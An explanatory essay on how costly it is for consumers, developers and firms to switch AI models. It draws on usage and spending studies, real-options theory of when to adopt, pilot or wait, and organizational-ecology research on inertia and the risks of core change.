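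Fradkin was puzzled that demand for Claude 3.7 Sonnet persisted even though switching to Gemini 2.5 Pro looked easy. Claude cost $3 per million tokens (the small units of text that suppliers bill for), while Gemini cost $1.25. Gemini also scored 73% on a coding benchmark, compared with 60% for Claude without its reasoning mode. Yet Claude remained more popular than Gemini in both coding apps that Fradkin examined. Developers may have known something about Claude's quality that the benchmark didn't measure, or may have used tools tuned for Claude.

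*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that updates this work with data to December 2025. It found that the ten most popular models on OpenRouter handled about 60% of its traffic in December, though none of them had existed in February. Much of this turnover came from developers moving to newer models from the same supplier, as the OpenAI customers in the first section could have done. The fall in use of Claude 3.5 nearly matched the rise in use of 3.7, and the same thing happened when Claude 4 replaced 3.7.

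Open-source models were about 87% cheaper than closed models with the same benchmark scores, but they handled only a quarter of the traffic by December. Either the benchmarks miss important differences in quality or many developers don't think the saving is worth the trouble of switching.

Customers can be slow to switch even when the model is identical. Several companies may host the same open-source model on OpenRouter at different prices. When one host raised its price by 10%, it lost only about 11% of its usage in the short run. That is a small loss when customers can get the same model elsewhere for less, even though hosts differ in speed and reliability. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so developers themselves may have reacted even less. Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimate comes from daily price changes and that demand may respond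 more over a longer period.

Firms often use several models but rely mainly on one. Demirer and colleagues also studied records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, where the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still used a single model for more than 90% of their work, although a substantial minority used a second one for at least 15%. The researchers interpret this as experimentation.

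However, nearly all the widely used models on Azure at that time came from OpenAI. The firms were mostly comparing one OpenAI model with another, so their behavior is weak evidence of how readily they would change supplier.

Some developers stay with a model much longer than others. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) grouped OpenRouter users by the month they started with a model and tracked how many kept using it. Most groups shrank fast, but about 40% of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it five months later. Aubakirova and colleagues think that these models were the first to handle certain jobs well enough, and that developers then built their systems around them and had little reason to switch.

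That is plausible, but people who adopt a model in its first month may also be unusually serious users who would have stayed with any good model. The data contain no text from the requests, so the researchers couldn't check which jobs the models had solved. The researchers work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and both companies have an interest in how this market looks. Each curve also follows a single model, so a developer who moves from Claude 4 to Claude 4.5 presumably counts as lost, although they may have changed only one line of code.

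Some developers who used DeepSeek left and came back two or three months later. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these developers tried alternatives and found DeepSeek better for their work. They could try another model without committing to it and switch back easily.

### Companies with several suppliers

Businesses cancel less often than consumers. Ramp (2026), using its business customers' spending data, found that about 4% of the businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic cancelled each month. At that rate, 61% would still be paying after a year, compared with 45% at best among consumers.

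Anthropic was growing fast at the time, but OpenAI was losing businesses no faster than Anthropic was. Ramp concluded that companies were adding Anthropic to what they already had, and found that 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. By May, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026), 34.4% of businesses were Anthropic customers, 32.3% were OpenAI customers, and 52% of those that used either used both. These figures imply that about 66% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. If the two reports cover comparable businesses, the overlap had shrunk within a few months, as it had among consumers.

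The May report also states that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding of almost no replacement, unless switching includes moving most of the work to Anthropic while keeping the old subscription. Payment records can't show whether this happened, because a company that pays two suppliers may give one of them 95% of its work.

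Companies may also pay for a second supplier as insurance. *Contested Ground* (2025) suggests that firms use several AI suppliers because earlier digital technologies left them locked in. Such a firm pays for the extra subscription partly to keep *c* low in the future.

### Replacing a model in a working application

Costs are highest when a company has built a model into software that customers or employees already use. In October 2026, the news site VentureBeat asked people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees whether their company had replaced the model in such an application during the past year. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 47% said yes. Those respondents described the extra engineering work as follows.

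| Extra work beyond changing the model | Share of companies that swapped |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 13% |
| More than that, but less than a few weeks | 17% |
| A few weeks, up to a month | 34% |
| More than a month | 36% |

In all, 70% needed a few weeks or more. In 45% of cases, performance fell and the company had to rework the application, or it went back to the old model. The other 55% said the new model did as well as the old one or better. That figure includes both companies that gained from the switch and companies that spent weeks on it without improving performance.

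PayPal moved its shopping agent to a smaller, faster model and then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on the company's own examples. Accuracy improved, but not enough. Ren Zhang, who leads PayPal's AI products, said the company later decided to do less fine-tuning because it takes a specialist team and must be repeated for each new model. Like a person's skill with a particular tool, fine-tuning improves results with one model but makes it harder to switch to another.

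Ben Kus, chief technology officer at Box, which sells software for storing and managing documents, described a less visible drawback of switching models. Engineers write instructions, choose tools and set up checks while working with one model, and these come to suit that model's behaviour. A new model may score higher on benchmarks but do worse inside the old software. Kus said the surrounding code, known as a harness, affects results more than the choice among leading models does. Box now tests combinations of harness and model.

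A direct swap is therefore also an unfair test of the new model, since the software was built for the old one. A company that goes back to the old model after a week may have fallen into the competency trap because its code, rather than its staff, is adapted to that model.

Many companies have installed gateways, which let engineers change models with a single line of code. A gateway removes the work of connecting to a new supplier, but not the work of checking and adapting the application. Varun Talwar, whose company Tetrate sells a router that chooses models automatically, said that customers start with one team and extend its use only if the answers are as good as before and costs have fallen.

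The engineering work needed to switch models can easily use up the savings from a lower price. Suppose a switch takes two engineers four weeks and each costs $4,000 a week, for a total of $32,000. If the new model is 20% cheaper, a company recovers that money within four months only if it was spending at least $40,000 a month on the old one. A company that was spending $5,000 a month would need almost three years.

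The survey relies on respondents' memory and judgment, and it had no questions about which parts of the application they reworked or why they swapped. Its percentages also cover only companies that swapped. Companies that expected a very difficult swap may have decided against it, in which case switching would be harder for a typical company than these answers suggest.

### Workers who use several tools

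The consulting firm BCG surveyed 1,488 employees and found that self-reported productivity was highest among people who used about three AI tools. It was lower among those who used only one and among those who used more than three. An obvious explanation is that each extra tool adds more to learn and check, and at some point this takes more time than the tool saves.

But the survey compared different people at one point in time, so it can't show that adding a fourth tool makes anyone less productive. People whose work is varied or badly organized may need more tools and also feel less productive. Others may have added a fourth tool because the first three weren't helping. And a worker with three tools may have a job that suits AI. To find the effect of the number of tools, researchers would have to assign the tools at random, or at least follow the same workers as they added and dropped them.

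Self-reports are a poor measure of productivity. In early 2025, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to be done with or without access to AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. If experienced developers can misjudge whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work, the small differences between users of two, three and four tools in BCG's survey may not reflect real differences in productivity.

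The slowdown may be partly because the developers were still learning the tool. Many had little experience with Cursor, the coding tool most of them used in the trial, and the only one with more than 50 hours of practice worked faster with AI. One developer's result doesn't prove that practice made the difference, and the others were also hard for AI to help because they had long experience working without it on code they knew thoroughly.

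In a follow-up that began later in 2025, developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, although both estimates were consistent with no gain. The true gain was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which removed some of the work where AI helped most. The change since the first trial could come from better tools, practice or the different mix of tasks, and METR can't separate these effects with its data.

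Whole firms can also lose output when they first adopt AI. McElheran and colleagues used US Census Bureau data on manufacturers that adopted AI in the years before chat assistants, and found that productivity fell after adoption, then recovered. Economists call this a J-curve. In the early years, a firm spends time and money on data, training and new ways of working, which bring in nothing until they are in place. Older firms lost the most. Nearly a third of their losses came from a decline in established management practices, such as monitoring production targets.

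The size of the fall is very uncertain. It averaged 1.3 percentage points in a simple comparison, but about 60 in an estimate that corrected for which firms chose to adopt AI. The direction is more credible than either number. The study covers firms adopting AI for the first time. A firm that switches from one AI tool to another has already collected its data and reorganized much of its work, so it should lose less.

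### From a browser tab to a production system

Most of these findings make sense given how much work a user has built around a tool. A consumer who asks a chatbot for recipes and travel plans can open another one and use it in the same way, leaving behind mainly old conversations and a few habits. When a developer moves from one Claude model to the next, the instructions and tools stay mostly the same. A company with a production application has adapted its prompts, tests, fine-tuning and customer promises to one model, and has to check all of them again when it switches.

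By the break-even rule, these differences matter far more than the choice between two leading tools. The company at the top of the Epoch index changes about every 17 weeks. If a freelancer loses two hours with each change of assistant, following the leader is worthwhile when the new tool saves 14 minutes a week over the old one. A company that needs 320 hours of engineering for each switch would have to save about 38 hours a week, roughly the working hours of one full-time employee.

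How deeply a tool is embedded doesn't fully explain why people stay with it. The OpenRouter developers who hardly reacted to the price of identical models had almost nothing to rebuild. Inattention better explains their behavior, and perhaps that of consumers who keep an old subscription. An inattentive user needs only a reminder to compare tools, while a company with a deeply embedded model needs an engineering budget.

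None of these studies measures *c*, all the work that one user loses by moving from one AI tool to another. Egan and colleagues have data on payments but not usage, the OpenRouter studies have data on usage but not output, and VentureBeat's respondents reported weeks of engineering but not the size of the team. METR compared working with AI to working without it. A trial that took people skilled with one AI tool and moved a random half of them to another would come much closer to measuring *c*.

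The cost of trying tools is even less well known. An hour with a free version doesn't appear in card data, and an engineer who tests a model and rejects it doesn't count as having swapped. No one has measured how quickly people lose their skill with a tool they have stopped using, which affects the cost of going back to it after a reversal.

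## Adopting now, running a pilot, or waiting

The break-even rule for switching compares switching today with staying put. A company that faces weeks of engineering work can also wait until it knows more about how AI will develop, or run a small pilot in the meantime. Economists analyse such choices with real-options theory. It treats the chance to invest as valuable in itself, like a financial option, which gives its holder the right but not the obligation to buy something later.

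### Why covering the cost isn't enough

Suppose an insurer can spend $100,000 to build an AI system for handling claims, and can't get the money back if the system disappoints. The system is equally likely to save $200,000 or $40,000 in total, and the insurer will know which in a year. The average saving is $120,000, so building now gains $20,000 on average. If the insurer waits, it will build only if the saving is $200,000. Waiting therefore gives it an even chance of a $100,000 gain next year, which is worth $45,000 today if the insurer values next year's money at 90% of this year's.

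Waiting is worth more because it avoids the bad outcome, a loss of $60,000. An insurer that builds now gives up the chance to avoid that loss and should count this as part of the cost. McDonald and Siegel (1982) made this argument in a working paper, *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, against the usual rule of investing whenever benefits exceed costs. In the published version, McDonald and Siegel (1986) found that under reasonable assumptions a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. The insurer's threshold is close to that. If both possible savings rose in the same proportion, their average would have to reach $220,000 before building now was as good as waiting.

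Dixit and Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) made this approach standard. In its simplest form, the cost *I* is fixed, while the project's value grows at an average rate *μ* and fluctuates with a yearly volatility *σ*. A firm with discount rate *r* should invest once the value reaches

*I* · *β*/(*β* − 1)

where *β* is the positive root of ½*σ*²*β*(*β* − 1) + *μβ* − *r* = 0. With a discount rate of 10% and growth of 2.5% a year, the hurdle is as follows.

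| Volatility per year | Value needed, as a multiple of the cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 |
| 10% | 1.53 |
| 20% | 1.90 |
| 40% | 2.95 |

The hurdle depends on the cost being unrecoverable. A freelancer who buys a $20 subscription can cancel after a bad month, so waiting for certainty would save at most $20.

A firm that buys one AI tool will soon have to decide about the next. Grenadier and Weiss (1997), in *Investment in technological innovations*, modelled a firm that faces a sequence of innovations and can't predict when they will arrive or how profitable they will be. Depending on the conditions, the firm's best strategy is to buy every innovation, buy an early one and keep it, skip a generation, or wait for a new generation and then buy the previous one. Waiting to buy the previous generation suits AI users with modest needs, since the price of a given level of performance falls fastest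 just after a model first reaches it. But firms in this model also get more out of later innovations by learning from the ones they adopt earlier, so it can make sense to adopt a tool even if the firm expects to replace it soon.

### Long computations and slow starships

The hurdle in the table is above 1 even when nothing is uncertain, because the project gains value over time. In two well-known puzzles, this growth is the only reason to wait.

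In 1999 the computing power available at a given price was doubling every 18 months, a trend known as Moore's law. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out when a researcher with a long calculation should buy a computer. The researcher buys one machine and keeps it until the job is done. If the job would take *N* months on today's machine, and the researcher waits *s* months before buying, it finishes after

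*s* + *N* · 2^(−*s*/18) months

If computer speed doubles every 18 months, delaying the purchase by a month shortens the run by about 1/26 of its length, because 18/ln 2 is about 26. Waiting therefore saves time only if the run would take more than 26 months. A job that would take 41.2 months today finishes soonest if the researcher waits a year, then buys a computer and runs it for 26 months, which is a little over three months faster than starting immediately.

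Waiting helps here only because the machine never gets faster after the researcher buys it. A researcher who started at once on rented computing power, and always moved the job to the latest machine, would finish the same work in about 25 months.

Kennedy's *Interstellar Travel* (2006) applies similar reasoning to a voyage to Barnard's Star, six light years away. At 150 kilometres per second the trip would take 12,000 years, according to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, and faster ships that left later would overtake the travellers. If every crew waits to avoid being overtaken, nobody ever leaves, which Kennedy calls an incentive trap. But there is a best time to go, which Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes as about 635 years from now, with a journey of 145 years. A crew that left after that would have a faster ship but would arrive later, because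 the extra speed wouldn't make up for the extra wait.

These figures fit a ship speed that doubles every century. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, found that vehicle speeds doubled every 15 years from an 1804 steam locomotive to the Voyager 1 probe. As with computers, waiting is pointless if the trip would take less than the doubling time divided by ln 2, or 21.6 years here. With Heller's doubling time, and ignoring relativity, the best departure for Barnard's Star is about 137 years away instead of 635.

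The estimated best date to start is therefore only as reliable as the forecast of progress. *Simulations* (2012), which discusses the same problem for scientific computing, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will eventually fail. Kennedy argues that travellers shouldn't wait in the hope of a breakthrough, and that leaving earlier may be better if growth changes.

An AI system can start saving work in its first week, whereas a half-finished calculation or voyage is worth nothing. Users who wait also miss what they would have learned by starting. One reader of Centauri Dreams ran a year-long calculation in 1982 on a $100,000 machine. A $400 home computer could later have done it in under two hours, but the reader pointed out that writing and testing the program had taught things that waiting would not have.

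### A model with three choices

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) combines these considerations in a two-period model. Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and business software, so there is reason for some caution about the paper's advice to firms, though its algebra is easy to check.

A firm's surplus from using AI for one period is *A* · *k* · *m*, where *A* is the size of the job, *k* is the firm's ability to use AI, and *m* is the quality of the available AI. The firm starts with ability *k*₀ and AI of quality *m*₀. In the next period, the best AI has quality *M*, which the firm can't know in advance and which averages *μ*. Full deployment has a cost *I* that the firm can't recover, and *δ* is the value today of one unit received next period.

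A firm that deploys now earns a surplus immediately and raises its ability by *d* through use. Its system then gains only a share *ρ* of the progress in AI. This share is its upgrade capture, the part of future progress that an installed system gains without a new round of investment. The expected value is

deploy = *A* · *k*₀ · *m*₀ − *I* + *δ* · *A* · (*k*₀ + *d*) · [*m*₀ + *ρ* · (*μ* − *m*₀)]

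A firm that waits earns nothing now, sees how good AI has become, and deploys only if that is profitable:

wait = *δ* · E[max(*A* · *k*₀ · *M* − *I*, 0)]

where E stands for the average over possible values of *M*. A firm that runs a pilot spends *p*, earns no surplus now, raises its ability by *ℓ*, and then has the same choice:

pilot = −*p* + *δ* · E[max(*A* · (*k*₀ + *ℓ*) · *M* − *I*, 0)]

Suppose the insurer's claims system would earn one unit of surplus per period with today's AI, so *A*, *k*₀ and *m*₀ are all 1. Deployment costs 1.2 units and *δ* is 0.9. By the next period, AI is equally likely to have stayed the same (*M* = 1) or become three times as good (*M* = 3). Deployment raises the insurer's ability by 0.1. A pilot costs 0.1 units and raises ability by 0.3, perhaps because staff on a pilot have time to study their mistakes.

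| Choice | Now | Next period, if AI stands still | Next period, if AI triples | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.81 |
| Pilot | −0.1 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.16 |
| Deploy, upgrade capture 0.2 | −0.2 | 1.1 | 1.54 | 0.99 |
| Deploy, upgrade capture 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.1 | 2.86 | 1.58 |

Deploying now is better than running the pilot once upgrade capture reaches about 0.37. Below that, the insurer does better to run the pilot now and build later. The pilot is better than waiting as long as it costs less than 0.45.

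Uncertainty affects only the value of waiting here. If AI were certain to double, the average would be the same and the pilot and deployment would be worth just as much, but waiting would be worth 0.72 instead of 0.81. Uncertainty raises the value of an option when the firm would decline to invest in some outcomes. The pilot is valuable in this case because it teaches the insurer enough to deploy profitably even if AI stands still, so the insurer has no bad outcome to avoid.

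Faster progress can be a reason to commit later, which Tewari calls the AI waiting paradox. Suppose the insurer expects AI to be half a unit better in either case, so *M* is 1.5 or 3.5. The pilot's value rises to about 1.75 and that of waiting to 1.17, but the value of deployment with an upgrade capture of 0.2 rises only to 1.09. Deployment used to be worth more than waiting, but is now worth less because it captures only a fifth of the progress. The upgrade capture needed to justify immediate deployment rises from 0.37 to 0.64.

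### Deploying now and rebuilding later

Most firms that deploy now can still pay for a new system in the next period, but the model rules this out, however much AI has improved. If the insurer can spend another 1.2 units on a new system when AI triples, it earns 1.1 × 3 − 1.2 = 2.1 units in that period instead of 1.54. Deploying now with an upgrade capture of 0.2 is then worth 1.24, more than the pilot's 1.16.

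The pilot is again the better choice if the replacement costs more than about 1.38, for instance because the insurer has to dismantle the old system first, or if both systems cost more than about 1.33 each. In the original case, one period's surplus covers 83% of the cost of deployment, so the insurer loses little by scrapping the system afterwards. In Tewari's main example, one period's surplus covers only 40% of the cost. With an upgrade capture of 0.2, a firm in that example would rebuild only if AI became more than 3.5 times as good, and the pilot remains the better choice.

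A low upgrade capture is a good reason to hold off on systems that take a long time to recover their cost. But if a tool will nearly recover its cost before the next large advance, a firm can deploy it now and expect to discard it later.

Firms can also build systems that capture more of the progress. Tewari suggests keeping the data, the tests and the software that directs the work separate from the model, so that engineers can replace the model without rebuilding everything else. Companies reported weeks of rework after swapping models, which suggests that many systems are far from full upgrade capture.

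Tewari's formulas treat this modular design as free, although it takes extra engineering and can make a system slower. In the worked case, raising upgrade capture from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.59 to the value of deployment. But an insurer that would otherwise run a pilot gains only 0.42 (1.58 minus 1.16), so it should pay no more than that for the modular version. If it could deploy now and rebuild later, the limit would be 0.34. A firm that pays more than this for flexibility would do better with a cheap system that it replaces later.

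### Rivals, wasted pilots and projects that never end

While the insurer runs its pilot, a competitor may deploy and win its customers. Tewari allows for this by subtracting the cost of delay from the value of waiting or piloting. With an upgrade capture of 0.2 and no rebuilding, the pilot is ahead of deployment by 0.17, so deployment would be the better choice if the lost customers were worth more than that. The calculation holds rivals' behaviour fixed, but a commitment may change it. *Quantifying the Strategic Option Value* describes the well-established view in game theory that an irreversible investment can influence competitors in useful ways. Unlike a pilot that the firm could drop next month, a large claims system might discourage a smaller insurer from building its own.

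The advantage of adopting early depends on whether the firm gets something that later adopters can't buy, such as long customer contracts or exclusive data. Being the first insurer to use a particular model isn't enough, because rivals can rent the same model next year, probably for less.

Another risk is that the insurer learns nothing of lasting use from the pilot. If *ℓ* is zero in the worked case, the pilot is worth 0.71, which is less than waiting. The pilot has to raise the insurer's ability by about 0.07 to beat waiting and by about 0.2 to beat deployment with low upgrade capture. Staff who spend three months perfecting instructions for one model may gain mostly tool-specific skill. They are more likely to learn something that still applies when the model changes if they find out which claims need human judgment, whether the system can lawfully use the customer records, and how to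 measure a good decision.

The formula also undervalues some pilots because it counts only gains in ability, while a pilot can also show that a job is unsuitable for AI. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the claims system would never work, and only a pilot can show whether it would. A pilot that shows this but teaches the insurer nothing else is worth 0.51, compared with 0.47 for waiting, because it saves the insurer from paying 1.2 for a useless system.

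That saving depends on someone being willing to stop. Adner and Levinthal argued in *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004) that managers of many business projects lack this discipline. The holder of a financial option can see its value on a given date and let it lapse. But the manager of a disappointing project can change its goal, look for another market or ask for more time, and it is hard to prove that none of this would work. AI pilots seem especially prone to this, since every few weeks a new model gives the team a reason to try again.

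A pilot can lose much of its value if managers will deploy whatever happens. If deployment costs 2 units instead of 1.2, the insurer should deploy after the pilot only if AI triples, and the pilot is worth 0.76. If its managers would deploy whether or not AI triples, the pilot is worth only 0.44, slightly less than waiting.

The usual remedy is to set a date, a budget and a minimum result before the pilot starts. Tewari recommends deciding in advance which observable results will lead the firm to deploy the tool and which will lead it to abandon the tool. Adner and Levinthal saw a drawback in strict criteria, because a project that fails at its original purpose sometimes proves useful for another. A firm can limit that drawback by ending the original pilot and testing the new purpose in a separate one with its own budget.

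### Do firms delay?

The theory predicts that firms will postpone investments they can't undo while the effects of AI remain uncertain. Gandhi, Kedia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Awaiting the Prompt?*. According to Tewari's summary, firms whose workforces were more exposed to generative AI reduced their investment after ChatGPT launched in late 2022. The researchers attribute the reduction to uncertainty and the option to wait.

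That fits the theory, but some exposed firms may have cut back because they expected AI to shrink their business, and others because they expected to need fewer staff and so less office space. If firms only postponed investment, it should return once they know more, but not if they gave it up for these other reasons.

A companion study, *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk* (Gandhi, Lu and colleagues, 2026), used American corporate bond prices from 2021 to 2024 to examine borrowing costs at firms exposed to generative AI. After ChatGPT's release, the extra interest that firms pay over the government rate rose by nearly 0.08 percentage points more for each additional standard deviation of exposure. The exposed firms' share prices also rose.

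Gandhi and colleagues explain the contrast by saying that AI gave these firms an option to reorganize their work, but nobody knew what reorganizing would cost or whether it would succeed. Shareholders gain most if it succeeds, while lenders get only their interest and can lose money if the firm fails. Stock option prices also showed that investors were more worried about large losses at exposed firms. These findings support the theory's premise that investors regard AI as a real but uncertain opportunity. They don't show that firms are waiting, and Gandhi and colleagues cite rising layoffs in the technology sector as evidence that some are already reorganizing.

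Reyes (2026), in *Uncertainty*, found a different response across the American economy. Reyes measured uncertainty about AI by the share of newspaper articles that discussed it from 2016 to April 2025, then estimated what happened after unexpected increases. Hourly wages fell by about 0.1% and stayed lower, and hours worked fell by nearly 0.2% before recovering after about ten months. Employment and industrial production hardly changed. Reyes concludes that uncertainty about AI works mainly by weakening workers' bargaining position rather than by postponing hiring or investment.

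This is better evidence about hiring than about investment. If firms had delayed recruitment on a large scale, total employment should have fallen more. But Reyes does not report business investment, and firms could have put off new AI systems without visibly affecting industrial production.

Firms can spend heavily on AI and still delay the investments that are hardest to undo. The Belfer Center (2026) cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, that businesses worldwide spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025. Much of a firm's AI spending can go to subscriptions and usage fees, which it can stop paying at short notice. An insurer, for example, can subscribe to AI tools by the month for every employee while putting off rebuilding its claims department around them.

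## Why organizations resist change, and when specialists outlast generalists

An insurer that keeps its old claims department may be waiting for better information, as real-options theory recommends. It may also be unable to change quickly, even if its managers want to. Organizational ecology, a branch of sociology that borrows population models from biology, treats this difficulty as normal for established organizations.

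### Adaptation and replacement

*Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (Singh and Lumsden, 1990) summarizes the field's classic claim that organizations face strong pressures to stay as they are once founded, so a population of organizations changes mainly because some close and others open.

Suppose 20 of a country's 100 translation agencies are built around AI, and five years later 50 out of 100 are. This could happen because 30 of the older agencies reorganized, or because 30 of them closed and founders opened 30 new agencies that used AI from the start. Adoption figures would be the same in both cases, even though no agency adapted in the second.

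The sociologist Michael Hannan, who founded organizational ecology with John Freeman, doubted that organizations adapt easily. According to an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, one of his starting points was to ask why so many would fail if they did. These failures are a reason for doubt but not proof, because adaptable firms can also fail through bad luck or lack of money.

### How reliability produces inertia

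Hannan and Freeman set out the main argument in 1984. Kelly and Amburgey (1991), in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, describe it in detail, and it comes down to four steps:

1. Clients, investors and employees favour organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they did.
2. An organization can do this only if its structure is reproducible, meaning that the same roles and procedures work the same way from one day to the next.
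3. Fixed goals and standard routines make a structure reproducible, but they also make it hard to change, partly because people protect arrangements that suit them.
4. Organizations that are hard to change therefore survive more often.

On this account, structural inertia is a by-product of the reliability that customers want. Kelly and Amburgey illustrate this demand with Eastern Airlines, which guaranteed every passenger on its shuttle a seat. On June 12, 1961, the airline provided an extra aircraft for one passenger when the scheduled flight was full, and the publicity more than made up for the loss.

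Selection can make a population more rigid even if no organization in it changes. Suppose 100 rigid firms each have a 5% chance of failing every year and 100 flexible firms each have a 10% chance. After ten years about 60 rigid and 35 flexible firms remain, so the rigid share has risen from 50% to 63%. Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, prove a general version, in which median inertia rises over time in a closed population. New firms can offset this if they start out more flexible.

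An organization's inertia is relative to how fast its environment changes. A company that needs six months to rebuild its software is flexible enough if the underlying technology changes once a decade, but inert if the leading AI supplier changes every four months and the company wants to switch each time.

Hannan and Freeman also separate an organization's core from its periphery. The core consists of its goals, its forms of authority, its main technology and the kinds of customers it serves. They expected changes to the core to be rare and dangerous, and changes to the periphery, such as a merger with a similar company, to do little harm.

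It is often unclear which features belong to the core. In *Shifting Gears, Shifting Niches*, Dobrev, Kim and Carroll (2003) point out that one study counted a new chief executive as a peripheral change, while another counted a new editor-in-chief as a core one. They prefer to define a core change by how many further, unplanned changes it sets off. This definition works well for AI tools. A law firm that gives its lawyers a new chat assistant may have to change little else, but one that lets software draft contracts may also have to change how it trains juniors, checks their work and bills clients.

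Core changes should be harder for large organizations, which have more connected parts, and for old ones, which have had longer to settle into routines. But young organizations have what Singh and Lumsden describe as a "liability of newness". They fail more often because their people are still learning their roles and because they have to win customers from established competitors. A core change puts an old organization partly back in this position, because its staff have to learn new roles and its customers can no longer be sure what they will get.

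### The destination and the journey

A well-aimed change can therefore still ruin the firm that makes it. Ecologists call the effect of the new position a content effect and the effect of getting there a process effect, a distinction Dobrev and colleagues take from Barnett and Carroll. A company that moves to a better AI system gains from the content effect, but missed deadlines and confused staff during the move may drive customers away.

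Suppose a firm has a 5% chance of failing each year if it stays as it is. A reorganization would eventually cut this to 3%, but the risk would be 10% in the first year, 7% in the second and 5% in the third.

| Years since the start | Chance of surviving without the change | Chance of surviving with one change | Chance of surviving with a new change every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 84% | 84% |
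| 4 | 81% | 77% | 70% |
| 6 | 74% | 73% | 59% |
| 10 | 60% | 64% | 41% |

The firm that changes once is ahead from the seventh year. The firm that reorganizes every two years keeps repeating the dangerous early period and never reaches the 3% risk that justified the change, so it would do badly even if every new system were good. Faster change in the environment therefore makes a firm's old position worse but also leaves less time to benefit from a new one.

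### What happened to newspapers, airlines and carmakers

The longest test is Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett's *Resetting The Clock* (1993), which covers 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years. A change immediately raised a newspaper's risk of failing, but the extra risk declined with time. A change also made another of the same type more likely, and this effect faded too. The effect of a change depended on the newspaper's age at the time.

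Process effects should produce this pattern, but it could also appear if many newspapers changed because they were already in trouble. Some of those would have closed soon afterwards whatever they did. The survivors would be mostly healthy, so the danger would appear to fade.

Kelly and Amburgey found no such rise in risk among 136 American airlines between 1962 and 1985. Broadening or narrowing what an airline carried (passengers, mail, parcels and freight) had no significant effect on its risk of failure, and neither did buying or selling other businesses.

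That is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The analysis covered only 62 failures, and airlines narrowed their business by selling subsidiaries only ten times. Such sales were estimated to increase risk, but the estimate is imprecise (coefficient 0.72, standard error 0.56), so the data are consistent with anything from no harm to substantial harm.

In October 1978 the United States stopped controlling which airlines could enter the industry and what they could charge. Kelly and Amburgey expected established airlines to respond by changing strategy more often. Instead, three of the four kinds of change became less common in their simpler analysis, and two did in the fuller one. They treat this as evidence against inertia theory. But the number of new airlines rose dramatically, so the industry changed through newcomers while existing airlines mostly kept their strategies, much as ecologists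 would expect.

Earlier studies that Kelly and Amburgey review also had mixed results. Changing the service area or the sponsor raised the risk of failure among voluntary organizations, but changing goals or structure did not. Among Californian savings and loan associations, three kinds of core change raised the risk and five had no effect.

Dobrev and colleagues studied records of 2,197 American carmakers from 1885 to 1981. They defined a firm's niche as the range of engine power across its models and a core change as a shift in the middle of that range. Their results support the view that the process of changing the core raises the risk of failure.

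They also give an example of a change that a firm wisely abandoned. In 1938 Ford tried to add a smaller car to its range. After several years of development, the new car was 600 pounds lighter than the regular Ford but only $36 cheaper to build, and Ford gave it up.

Beck, Brüderl and Woywode (2002), in *The Causes and Consequences of Organizational Change*, attribute the wide disagreement among studies to differences between firms that researchers don't observe. Suppose firm A earns 10 a year and firm B earns 4. After five years A expands, and its profit falls to 8 a year for the next five, while B's stays the same. The expansion has cost A 2 a year. But a researcher who pools the data finds an average profit of 8 in the years after a change and 6 in all the others, and concludes that expanding pays. For changes that firms make in desperation, such as replacing the boss, pooling the data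 has the opposite effect and makes the change look worse than it is.

Comparing each firm with its own past removes this error, as long as the hidden differences stay constant. When Beck and colleagues did this for growth and for repeated changes, their results differed greatly from those of standard methods. The method doesn't work for survival, because a firm that fails has no earlier failures to compare. Most ecological tests use survival, so the error may have affected the studies that found harm as well as those that didn't.

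The same problem affects the finding that change makes further change more likely, which ecologists call momentum. Suppose half of all firms have a 10% chance of changing each year and the other half have a 40% chance. On average, 25% of all firms change in the first year. Four fifths of the firms that change come from the half with the 40% chance, so the firms that changed have an average chance of 34% of changing again the next year. This increase looks like momentum, even though no firm's chance of changing has risen.

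If momentum is real, people who like new tools risk switching too often. Dobrev and colleagues found that carmakers changed position less often when the leading firms' positions were stable, but that this effect was weaker among carmakers that had changed often before. A company that has moved its software to a new model three times may move it a fourth time because its engineers know how, even if the new model isn't worth the switch.

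Based on these tests, it is reasonable to expect some core changes to be dangerous at first, but the tests don't provide a multiplier that a manager could apply to an AI project. They also measure closure or exit, so they don't count the money a firm can lose on a failed reorganization without closing.

### Can a firm learn to change?

Inertia theory assumes that routines keep organizations from changing. Teece, Pisano and Shuen (1997), in *Dynamic Capabilities and Strategic Management*, argued that some firms are good at building new skills and recombining old ones as their markets change. A firm can also have routines for changing. For example, a software company might run the same 200 test cases on every important new model and have one engineer decide whether to adopt it.

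The disagreement with ecologists is smaller than it first appears. Teece and colleagues thought that a firm's assets and history limit what it can do next. Ecologists accept that organizations change, but doubt that most can change fast enough, and in the right direction, to keep up.

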